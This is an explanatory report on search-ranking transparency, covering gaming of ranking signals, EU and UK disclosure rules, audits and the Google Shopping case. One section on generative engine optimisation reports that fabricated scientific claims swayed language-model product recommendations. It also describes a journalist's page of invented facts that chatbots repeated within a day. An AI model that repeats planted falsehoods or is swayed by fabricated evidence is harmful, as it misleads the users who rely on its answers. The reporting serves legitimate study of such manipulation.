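Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, question the assumption that people who can look inside a system will understand it and be able to hold somebody responsible for it. They describe ten limits of this ideal. For example, looking at a system can take the place of understanding how it behaves. An organisation can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. Systems also change, so what people see at one moment may not apply later. Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to demand changes. They recommend looking across a system, at its code and the people and institutions around it.

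The Google material supports much of this. A searcher gains almost nothing from a list of 14,014 attributes. Lehman's slides are more informative because he explains what the engineers were trying to do, and his testimony is more informative still because a lawyer could ask him what he had meant. King makes a similar comparison between the Google leak and an earlier one from Yandex, the Russian search engine. The Yandex leak contained source code without the thinking behind it, whereas Google's included some of the thinking but no code.

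Even a partial view can be useful, because a single confirmed fact is enough to disprove a flat denial, as Kim's remark about Chrome data did. Showing that a ranking is fair requires far more, because any part that remains hidden could slant the results.

### The case for general descriptions

Operators argue that most people need only the broad principles. In his 2023 conference talk, Sullivan asked why Google doesn't give details of its interaction signals and answered, "Because what would you do?" He thought publishers would focus on particular measurements instead of making good pages. The internal guidance in Google's *Ranking for Research* describes attempts to manipulate results as "continuous, sophisticated, and well-funded". Details also go out of date quickly at 13 changes a day, and searchers rarely ask for them.

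When Google announced that it would rank mobile-friendly sites higher in searches from phones, website owners could act on that without knowing how much weight mobile-friendliness carried. This is a reasonable example of an operator and its audience wanting the same thing.

It is weaker where their interests differ. The same presentation gives other reasons for discretion, including frequent lawsuits, competitors and bad press. It tells staff to avoid remarks that could seem anticompetitive, such as asking why a product from Google's parent company doesn't rank higher, and adds, "We do not do such things." That may well be true, but a broad description of relevance and quality would read the same if Google did do such things, so a competitor or regulator has good reason to want more detail.

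### Which disclosures can be checked, and by whom

| Kind of disclosure | What outsiders can check | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| General list of signals | Whether changing a page in one respect seems to move it | Publishers and consultants, roughly |
| Rater guidelines | Whether the results shown meet the stated standard | Anyone with time to grade pages |
| Denial that a signal exists | Very little from the results alone | Someone with internal records or the power to question staff |
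| Code without trained parameters | Which written rules and steps it contains | Programmers |
| Code with parameters and sample data | How the published version treats test cases | Researchers with enough computing power |

The last two rows apply only to the published version. To confirm that an operator runs that version, someone has to inspect its servers or compare the published system's predictions with what real users see.

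Of the sources described here, the trial offered the most direct test of Google's statements, because the government's lawyers had internal documents and could question the people who wrote them. The public got only part of the result. When Lehman was asked whether Google's public position on clicks was accurate, his lawyer objected that the answers might reveal trade secrets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let Lehman describe the position in open court, then closed the session for the rest of the government's questions that afternoon, and the next 27 pages of the public transcript are blank.

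## Does publishing the ranking rules help those who want to cheat them?

Udi Manber, who then ran search quality at Google, gave two reasons for keeping its ranking formulas secret in *Introduction to Google Search Quality* (2008), "competition and abuse". Competitors could copy the formulas, and publishers could use them to push undeserving pages up the results. Only the abuse directly concerns searchers, and Google has repeated that reason ever since.

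### The operators' argument

A ranking signal is useful because it tends to correlate with quality, but that correlation can weaken once publishers start aiming for the signal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school could predict applicants' success by counting their parents' books. If parents found out, they could fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the count would no longer predict much. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target.

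Security experts generally distrust systems that are safe only if nobody knows how they work. A good cipher stays safe even if its design is public, as long as the key stays secret. At a conference in 2008, a search researcher asked Amit Singhal of Google why search didn't follow the same principle. According to The Noisy Channel (2008), the researcher's blog, Singhal replied that relevance is subjective, which makes it harder to protect by design. A ranking also has no obvious equivalent of a key, because publishers write the pages that the operator measures. In The Noisy Channel (2010), the researcher still hoped for a ranking that would be safe to publish, but conceded that nobody had developed one and that complete transparency would hurt searchers.

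Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, made a more specific case in an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), writing that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity." Google gives each page in its index a spam score. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate websites and fill them with spam. If they had Google's scores, they could pick the sites that Google suspects least. Reid was opposing a court order to share the scores with competitors, but the danger she described is plausible. It would exist even if Google never revealed how it calculates the scores.

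### When cheating pays

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can alter what the decision-maker measures. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Applicants then change their measured features if acceptance is worth more to them than what they give up to make the change. The decision-maker wants to judge applicants as they were before the change, so it has to account for their reactions when choosing the rule.

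Suppose that a top ranking is worth 100 to the publisher of a poor page. Faking a good text match costs 5, earning links from independent sites costs 150, and faking a third signal costs 40. For simplicity, assume that any one of these signals would be enough to win the top ranking if the search engine used it. If the operator keeps its signals secret, the publisher thinks each has a one-in-four chance of working.

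| Signal | Cost | Gain if the signal is public | Expected gain if it is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | 5 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 25 − 5 = 20 |
| Third signal | 40 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 25 − 40 = −15 |
| Independent links | 150 | 100 − 150 = −50 | 25 − 150 = −125 |

If the operator reveals only that it uses text match and links, the publisher will fake the text match and leave the links alone. Secrecy about these two signals wouldn't change either decision. Faking the text match costs 5, so it is worth trying on a guess, and faking the links isn't worthwhile even when the publisher knows they count. Secrecy changes the publisher's decision only for the third signal, which is worth faking only if the publisher is sure the operator uses it.

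Whether the cost of faking a signal deters cheating depends on how much a top ranking is worth. If a top ranking were worth 200 to an insurance company, the company would profit from spending 150 to buy or build links. An operator might therefore safely publish a signal for recipe searches, where a top ranking is worth less, but should keep the same signal secret for insurance searches.

Some ranking signals are worth disclosing because publishers who chase them improve their pages, for example by making them readable on a phone. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar case in hiring. An employer uses one feature that makes workers more productive, such as education, and another that is correlated with talent but is very easy to fake. If the employer publishes its rule, everyone fakes the second feature, so talented applicants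 have to invest more in the first to stand out. Under a broad range of conditions, the employer gains from publishing, but the applicants often lose because they have to make the extra investment. In search, publishers would have to do the extra work, and searchers would gain only if it led to better pages.

### Goals, signals, weights and scores

An operator can disclose its ranking in varying degrees of detail, and the risk depends on how much it gives away:

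| What the operator publishes | Example | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Reviews should come from people who have used the product | Little that the results don't already suggest |
| Signals | Text match and independent links affect rank | A list of things to fake |
| Exact weights | Text match makes up half of the score | The cheapest way to overtake a particular page |
| Scores of individual pages | This site has a low spam score | A way to test fakes or choose a site to take over |

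Honest publishers rarely need to know weights or individual scores, which are more useful to someone looking for the least effort that will get a good ranking. Search systems may also be able to release only part of a rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a model in which the decision-maker reveals information gradually, so that qualified applicants learn enough to pass but unqualified ones don't learn enough to cheat.

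### Cheating without the rules

Search engine optimisation grew into an industry while Google kept its formulas secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a report that by 2016 companies were spending many millions of dollars a year on changing their websites to rank higher. Some of that work helps searchers, but the content farms described earlier also flourished in this period.

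Publishers can learn a lot from the results page itself. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reviews ranking competitions in which the less successful publishers, whether people or AI agents, copied the pages at the top. The copying made the pages more alike, which gave searchers less variety. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) found the same copying when publishers tried to rank for several queries with a single page. Publishers found this much harder when a neural model ranked the pages, which suggests that an operator can make cheating harder by changing the ranker instead of hiding it.

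Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules can leak, as Google's documentation did in 2024, and because outsiders can often infer them from decisions. A company with thousands of pages can change some and compare their ranks with those of the unchanged pages, or hire former insiders. The owner of a small shop can do neither, so secret rules may handicap honest small publishers more than professional manipulators.

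In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) found this kind of inequality in a simulation based on 20,222 records from Prosper, an American lending site. The simulated lender used a rule designed to withstand gaming by applicants who knew it, but kept the rule secret, so applicants had to guess it from other people's results. When they had only a few results to learn from, the lender refused about half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under a public rule. It had set a high threshold because it expected everyone to improve their figures, and these applicants improved the wrong ones or improved them too little. Ghalme and colleagues also used the site's social network to show how applicants with few useful connections could guess wrongly and miss out on a loan.

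### Does openness make decisions worse?

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. A positive value means secrecy makes the lender's decisions worse, though the value can also be negative. In the simulation, the difference was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples and still about 4 when they saw 4,096. The researchers calculated the applicants' reactions instead of observing real people.

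Björkegren and colleagues did observe real people, and their results are more favourable to secrecy. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings to people whom it classified as, for instance, high earners. When some participants learned the rule it used, standard rules lost an average of 23 percent of their accuracy. The loss was only about 8 percent for rules designed to anticipate gaming, which took account of how hard each behaviour was to change. Sending extra texts was easier than making extra calls, and outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. Incoming calls resemble links in that somebody else has to cooperate.

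*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) reports that people who had not seen the rule often failed even to change their behaviour in the right direction. Secrecy would probably confuse search consultants less than these participants, because consultants can test their guesses for years.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The standard rules in Kenya did not account for gaming, so they performed worse when people learned how to game them. The lender's rule was designed on the assumption that applicants would know how to game it, and it performed worse when they were badly informed. Operators that have done nothing to make their signals robust therefore have the most to gain from secrecy.

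Secrecy can also make it harder for the operator to learn. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a decision-maker that keeps updating its rule while applicants respond to an average of past rules. Google's 13 changes a day might put publishers in a similar position. Applicants who can see that they have no chance leave their features alone, but those who are guessing may change them anyway, which hides what they were really like. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes. Under some conditions, the multiple is roughly

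1 / (1 − γ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when applicants give more weight to old rules. With γ at 0.9, the decision-maker could make about ten times as many mistakes. This is a bound on how bad things can get, and ordinary results may be much better.

In most of this research, the decision-maker can accept everyone who qualifies. But a results page has only about ten places, so a publisher who successfully fakes a signal pushes another down. The studies are therefore better evidence of which signals are vulnerable than of how much a search engine would lose by publishing them.

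### Optimising for AI answers

Publishers now also try to influence the answers that language models write, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Aggarwal and co-authors introduced the idea in 2024. According to Tannenbaum, they found in controlled tests that several kinds of changes to a page's content could make it more visible in AI answers. Later studies have had mixed results.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four language models rank five product pages. Rewriting one page in a recommended style, without changing its facts, barely improved its position. Replacing the page's brand with an invented one lowered its position.

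Inventing facts worked much better. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten products, nine of which had made-up brand names. When all ten had identical specifications, the models chose the real brand every time. In head-to-head comparisons, the models chose an unknown brand about 4 percent of the time, but 73 percent of the time when its description included fabricated scientific evidence. This evidence had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in customer ratings. The models were probably unusually easy to sway because the products were otherwise identical.

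The advantage almost disappeared when every unknown brand made such claims:

| Unknown brands making such claims | Recommendations that went to the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 100% |
| 1 of 9 | 19.8% |
| 3 of 9 | 55.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 75.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 93.8% |

A brand that made these claims alone won 80 percent of the recommendations. When all nine made them, they shared 6.2 percent, or about 0.7 percent each. But a brand that stopped while the others continued would get nothing, so each had a reason to continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also an example of Goodhart's law, since the models went back to choosing the familiar name once the claims no longer distinguished one product from another. No operator had published a rule that rewarded such claims, but anyone could have discovered the effect by trying them.

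In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort cheating can take. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes writing a page of invented facts on his own website to get both companies' systems to name him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, although Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that the topic was easy to dominate because hardly anyone searches for it. The same page would have had much less influence on a question that thousands of other pages answer. Chu and Hou recommend that operators verify sources, which would make fakes harder to pass off whether or not cheats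 knew about the checks.

### Whom secrecy protects

Keeping ranking information secret protects searchers when a publisher could use it to rank higher without improving the page. Examples include spam scores, spam filter thresholds and the exact weights of signals that are fairly easy to fake. A British rule exempts information from disclosure if it could enable manipulation, which makes sense in these cases.

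Even sensitive information can be shared with some outsiders without becoming public. In September 2025, the court in the Google antitrust case ordered the company to share its spam scores and some other index data with competitors (Fortune, 2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of December 2025 limits this to qualified competitors, which must meet security standards, undergo regular audits and requalify every year. Google had asked for the yearly requalification, and the court agreed that an audit might come too late to prevent harm. In May 2026 the judge refused to suspend the order during Google's appeal. The sharing was still months away, and nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

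Secrecy mainly protects the operator when the information would help competitors or critics but not cheats. Protection from competitors can still benefit searchers indirectly, because a company has less reason to invest in better ranking if others can copy it immediately. The benefit to searchers is less clear when an operator hides how it treats its own products. Revealing a bonus for the operator's own pages would not help cheats, because outside publishers cannot fake being owned by the operator.

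Publishing such a rule would also help outsiders catch the operator breaking it. In the invented search engine described earlier, a secret bonus lifted the operator's page D above page B. If the operator had published its weights and promised that nothing else affected the ranking, anyone able to measure the signals could have calculated that D belonged below B.

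## What does the law make operators disclose, and to whom?

The European Union and the United Kingdom require search engines to disclose some information about how they rank results, but not to publish their ranking formulas. Most of this information goes to people other than searchers. Publishers get general descriptions and, in Britain, advance notice of some changes. Competitors can apply for anonymised records of what people searched for and clicked. Regulators can demand explanations and internal documents. Searchers get labels on advertisements, and they can read public descriptions of ranking if they look for them.

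### Descriptions for publishers in the EU

The EU's main law on describing rankings is Regulation 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020. It protects businesses that depend on platforms and search engines to reach customers. Article 5 requires a search engine's operator to publish the main parameters that determine its ranking and their relative importance. Parameters include general criteria, individual ranking signals and any mechanism for demoting pages. The description must be easy to find, up to date and in plain language.

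If businesses can pay to rank higher, directly or indirectly, the operator must describe how this works and what effect it has. Article 7 also requires operators to describe any different treatment they give their own products. The operator of the invented search engine described earlier would have to reveal the secret bonus that put its own page D first.

Operators do not have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. In non-binding guidelines from December 2020, the European Commission advises operators to explain their parameters rather than just list them. Under the guidelines, commercial sensitivity alone does not justify withholding the main parameters.

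A description can meet these standards without determining the order of results. Suppose the operator of the invented search engine states that text match matters most, followed by links and then freshness. That statement is true of the original weights, which rank page B above page A, but it is also true of weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which rank A above B by 0.73 to 0.67.

Google's public account of its ranking shows how little detail a description can contain in practice. Google mentions clicks only briefly and says only that the weights vary with the query. A publisher can't tell from this whether clicks usually count for more than links, so it is debatable whether Google has described their relative importance, as the regulation requires. In its first review of the regulation, in 2023, the Commission found that compliance was still incomplete and that many businesses didn't know their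 rights.

### The proposed repeal

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing Regulation 2019/1150 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Digital Services Act, a later EU law on online platforms and search engines, had made parts of the regulation redundant. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, also describes some older platform rules as "obsolete".

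The repeal of the P2B Regulation had not become law by late October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one. Negotiations can't start until it does. The governments may not want a complete repeal. The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), describes a compromise that would keep some of the regulation's articles and review them every three years. The Dutch government published its concerns about the repeal in March, in Rijksoverheid's *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* (2026).

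The argument that the regulation is redundant is weaker for search engines than for other platforms. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, but it doesn't mention search engines. EU consumer law has a similar rule for marketplaces and comparison sites, but it exempts search engines. If the EU repealed the regulation's Article 5 without replacing it, Google would still have to rank results under transparent and fair conditions, because the EU's Digital Markets Act requires this of the largest companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Microsoft's Bing is not a gatekeeper, so it and smaller search engines might no longer have any clear duty to describe their ranking.

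### Advance notice for publishers in Britain

Britain has a more demanding rule, but it applies only to Google. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can impose conduct requirements on companies with the legal designation "strategic market status". It gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. Publishers had complained that Google promoted and demoted pages unfairly, gave too little warning of changes, and offered no effective way to raise concerns. The CMA responded on 17 June 2026 with a requirement, which it explains in *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's short summary, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*.

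Google will have to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It must not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has opted out of letting Google's AI use its content, or has exercised legal rights against the company. It must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to competing ones. The rule covers ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode shown to anyone in the UK, but not advertisements.

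Some publishers asked the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify. It declined, saying the plain meaning was clear enough. That may make subtle favouritism hard to prove. A secret bonus for Google's own pages would obviously break the rule, but a signal that favours videos would apply to everyone equally and still help YouTube, which Google owns. Whether it was fair would depend on how often searchers wanted a video.

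#### Which changes Google must announce

Google must tell publishers about two kinds of change before introducing them in the UK:

| | Actionable change | Significant and explainable change |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Publishers can do something to avoid or reduce its effect on their ranking | It may shift rankings significantly, and Google can explain what is changing and why |
| Minimum notice | 30 business days (six weeks) | 15 business days (three weeks) |
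| Example | A policy against pages that hijack the browser's back button | BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2019 to interpret queries |

The inclusion of BERT suggests that Google only has to explain in general terms what a new system does, since even its engineers can't say precisely what such models have learned. But the word "explainable" may leave out some changes. If Google introduced a learned model that reordered many results in ways it couldn't explain, and publishers could do nothing about it, neither definition would clearly apply. Outsiders would find such changes the hardest to understand on their own.

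The CMA also lists information that Google doesn't have to give when it announces a change. Google needn't describe minor everyday improvements, which presumably make up most of its thousands of changes a year. It can withhold anything that could lead to manipulation or undermine the purpose of the change, as well as commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate business interests.

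Britain's exemption for manipulation is broader than the EU's. Regulation 2019/1150 protects information only if disclosure would enable manipulation "with reasonable certainty", whereas in Britain it is enough that disclosure could do so. Almost any detail about a ranking signal could help somebody cheat, so a cautious company could stretch the exemption well beyond spam thresholds, for which it is easy to justify. A company could also stretch the exemption for business interests. Google's internal guidance listed lawsuits and bad press as reasons for discretion, and the CMA may have to decide whether avoiding these is a legitimate interest.

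#### What happens when a change does damage

Google must let publishers report changes that harm how a market works in ways that don't reflect the change's purpose. If at least 50 publishers give feedback on one change within 30 business days after its rollout ends, Google must notify the CMA. Several complaints from one publisher count as one, but separate brands in the same corporate group count separately. Google can disregard complaints that concern only one publisher's rank relative to another's, or that object to the policy behind the change.

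A threshold of 50 complaints is high for a small market. If only 30 companies compare ferry prices and each has one website, a change could ruin all of them without reaching the threshold. In a larger market, if one in 20 affected publishers complained in time, a change would have to affect 1,000 publishers to reach the threshold. Some companies had argued that the CMA should consider commercial damage as well as the number of complaints. Publishers can still write to the CMA directly, and it can investigate without a notification from Google.

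Publishers get stronger rights when a person at Google, rather than an algorithm, has penalised their site. They can ask Google to reconsider, and the CMA expects an answer within 14 business days. If Google has manually removed a site from its index, the publisher can also use an independent dispute process. Several publishers wanted a similar right to appeal algorithmic demotions, but the CMA didn't grant one.

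#### What Google objected to

Google argued that the proposed requirement would cost more than the CMA had estimated and that the evidence for its benefits was thin. The CMA replied that the benefits would exceed the costs if the requirement made Google's search even 0.01 percent more valuable. It nevertheless changed several parts of its proposal:

| What the CMA proposed in January 2026 | What Google argued | What the CMA decided |
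|---|---|---|
| 30 business days' notice of every material change | Delay can expose users to spam and malware, and 15 days is enough if publishers can't act on the change | Agreed |
| Google investigates possible harm to markets and publishes a report | Judging markets is the regulator's job | Agreed, and the CMA will do it |
| An independent audit of Google's ranking processes at the start | Google should audit itself under the CMA's oversight | No initial audit, but Google must submit an implementation plan and details of its internal policies |
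| Compliance reports every six months | Annual reports are enough | Every six months in the first year, then annually if the CMA is satisfied |
| A general assurance that Google can introduce new features | Google needs up to six months to test both new features and improvements before it treats rivals equally | Six months for new features only, and improvements need the CMA's approval |
| Google may withhold commercially sensitive information | It should also be able to withhold its proxy signals and anything that could help people manipulate results | Added an exemption for manipulation but not one for proxy signals |

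The CMA had good reasons for some of these concessions. Three extra weeks' notice is of little use to a publisher who can't respond, and a company is a poor judge of whether it has damaged a market. The public loses more from the other changes. The original plan would have let anyone read Google's report on a harmful change, but under the final plan Google and the CMA will discuss the harm between themselves. The independent audit would have given the regulator a starting point that didn't depend on Google's own account. The CMA can still commission an outside expert, but it would first need a reason for concern.

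### Search records for competitors

The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms, but a legally required disclosure can still contain little useful information. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's first attempt to comply removed between 90 and 100 percent of the unique search queries from the dataset and excluded AI chatbots that offer search. Competitors made no meaningful use of the remaining data.

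After two years of talks, the Commission decided on 16 July 2026 exactly what Google must share. The records include the queries people typed, the results they saw, the position of each result and what they did with it. Google has to protect the people who made the searches in three main steps:

1. It removes names, internet addresses and precise times, so that nobody can link one person's searches together.
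2. It deletes searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords or street addresses.
3. It generalises details or deletes searches until every user is in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language.

To qualify for Google's search data, a company must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered a search engine there for two years or be a newer company with more than €50 million in investment. Independent auditors will check its safeguards before it receives any data and at least once a year afterwards. Each company can receive data for up to five years, and records arrive at least a week after the search. Google can charge for the cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return. The Commission told Google to finish the dataset by November 2026 and set its prices by January 2027.

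Google doesn't have to share its algorithms. Its engineers have said that outsiders could approximate some of its signals if they had enough queries and results, but the decision forbids recipients from systematically copying Google's results. It also forbids recipients from using the data to train general-purpose AI models.

In principle, a competitor could look for signs of slant in these records, such as searchers regularly skipping the top result for laptops and choosing the third. But the records cover only results that people saw, not pages that Google left out. Recipients may use the data only to improve their own search services and may not pass it on, so they could not give it to a journalist or a consumer group. Searchers might benefit indirectly if the data helped a competitor become good enough to provide a useful second opinion.

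### Explanations for regulators

The Digital Services Act gives regulators access that nobody else gets. Under Article 40, the Commission can ask very large platforms and search engines to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. These companies must also assess the risks their services pose to society and pay for independent audits. They publish reports on both but can remove confidential information. Approved researchers can also apply for data.

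These duties now extend to ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

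The Act defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, but it also answers many questions without searching. This distinction matters because a user may not know whether a particular recommendation came from a search or from the model's training. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only a fraction of ChatGPT's users use the search function. They expect many questions about the designation to be settled only as the Commission begins supervising the service.

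Operators must assess risks including threats to elections, fundamental rights, public security and users' health. Slanted chatbot answers about candidates would clearly qualify. A slanted laptop recommendation fits less obviously, although the Act counts consumer protection among the fundamental rights. Risk assessments may therefore cover political slant in much more detail than commercial slant.

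Confidentiality limits what the public learns even when a regulator has seen everything. In the published version of its ranking decision, the CMA redacted the number of days within which Google had offered to answer complaints.

### What reaches the searcher

EU consumer law gives searchers one direct protection on the results page. Operators must clearly disclose any advertisement in the results and any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. The rule covers indirect payments, such as a higher commission on each sale, but not money paid to someone other than the operator, such as a reviewer whose page a chatbot cites. The bookshop experiment suggests that even a legally required label may do little to change what people choose.

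Marketplaces and comparison sites must explain the main ranking parameters and their relative importance in a section that people can easily reach from the results. For search engines, Article 5 of Regulation 2019/1150 requires only that the description be easily and publicly available. Someone comparing hotels therefore has a legal right to a nearby explanation on a booking site but not on a general search engine.

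Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour). A searcher could run the same query with and without profiling to see how much it changed the results. The comparison would not reveal a ranking bonus for the operator's own products, because the bonus would affect both versions.

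None of these laws entitles a searcher to learn why a particular page ranked first or which pages the operator rejected. The British notices are for publishers, and the European search records are for competitors. A searcher could read the public descriptions, but people who have never noticed Google's "About this result" panel are unlikely to look for them.

The parts of these laws that restrict what operators do may help searchers most. If Google obeys the British ban on favouring its advertisers, searchers in the UK will get fairer results without having to read any disclosures. They will have to rely on the CMA to find out if Google breaks the ban.

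## Can outside auditors find what searchers cannot see?

An audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs or internals by someone other than its builders. Auditors can detect slants that searchers miss because auditors compare thousands of results, while a searcher usually sees one short list. Even the volunteers in the Glasgow workshops, who were looking for faults, at first accepted a doctored page.

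### How many results does it take?

Suppose an operator's own products would fill 20 percent of the places in a fair ranking, and the operator secretly raises this to 25 percent. On a page of ten results, the difference averages half a result. A page with four or more of the operator's products would appear 12 percent of the time under the fair ranking and 22 percent under the slanted one, so seeing such a page is only weak evidence that the ranking is slanted.

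An auditor could instead collect many results from before and after the suspected change. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of this size. With shares of 0.20 and 0.25,

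n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

Small slants take large samples to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the shares. If the operator raised its share to only 22.5 percent, the auditor would need about 4,200 results in each group.

The formula also assumes that the observations are independent, but results on the same page answer the same query and tend to resemble one another. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by

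1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of results on a page and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten results and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The auditor then needs about 2,070 results in each group, or 207 pages instead of 109. Running one query 207 times would not do, because the pages would be nearly identical. The auditor needs many different queries, and the conclusion applies only to queries like those.

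### Four ways to collect evidence

| Method | What auditors obtain | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Automated queries | Many results pages, under conditions the auditors control | Real people may type different queries |
| Simulated users | The effect of an invented location, device or browsing history | The invented person may resemble nobody |
| Browser data from volunteers | Pages that real people saw and what they clicked | Volunteers may be unusual, and their queries differ |
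| Inspection with legal powers | Internal documents, records and testimony | It is slow, and much of the evidence stays confidential |

Simulated users are best for isolating a cause. An auditor can send the same query at the same moment from two simulated users that differ only in location, and from a third identical to the first to measure how much the results vary by chance. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) call results collected from simulated users "hypothetical exposure" because they only estimate what real people might have seen.

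With the first three methods, auditors see only what the engine displays. They can't tell whether a missing page ranked 11th, was dropped at the first cut or was never in the index. Audits of AI citations have the same limitation. Only someone with access to internal records can trace a missing page through every stage.

### The Google Shopping case

Comparison shopping services gather offers from many online sellers so that people can compare prices. Google entered this market in Europe in 2004 with Froogle, later renamed Google Shopping. Companies and consumer associations began complaining to the European Commission in November 2009 that Google favoured its own service.

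The EU's *Judgment of the General Court* (2021) describes two separate systems at Google. Google crawled rival comparison sites like any other websites and ranked them with its general algorithms. Its own product results came from a database that sellers filled. Google selected these results with different algorithms and displayed them in a box on the results page. Google said it had built this system because ordinary search methods did not always return the most relevant results for shopping queries.

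The European Commission's investigators examined 5.2 terabytes of real search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries. According to *Antitrust* (2017), the press release announcing the Commission's decision, Google placed its own service at or near the top of the page, while its general algorithms demoted competitors. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on average only on page four. A searcher would have had no particular reason to read through more than 30 results to find it.

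Few searchers look past the first page, partly because the top results are better and partly because they come first. The Commission cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

Traffic to some competitors fell suddenly after the demotions, by 85 percent in the United Kingdom, up to 92 percent in Germany and 80 percent in France. The European Commission said other factors could not explain these drops. It also reported that traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom since the practice began there in 2008. That figure is weaker evidence, because a service can grow for many reasons over nine years.

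In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat competing services and its own equally. The General Court upheld the fine in 2021 but annulled the finding that Google had also harmed competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 10 September 2024, nearly 15 years after the first complaints (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024).

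The Court of Justice of the EU also said that a dominant company does not automatically break the law by favouring its own services. Google's conduct was unlawful because of the characteristics of the market and the specific circumstances. A Google spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the judgment concerned "a very specific set of facts" and that the company's 2017 changes had generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services.

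The Digital Markets Act has since made such cases easier to bring. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search, including shopping, hotels, transport and sports results, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The €890 million total includes a separate fine over Google's app store.

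PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the Commission did not have to prove harm under this law. The Commission compared how prominently Google displayed its own services and similar services from other companies, considering features such as pictures, filters and dedicated tabs. Google argued that these displays were search results in another format and that the Commission had no evidence of harm to competitors or users.

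### What Google showed and what people clicked

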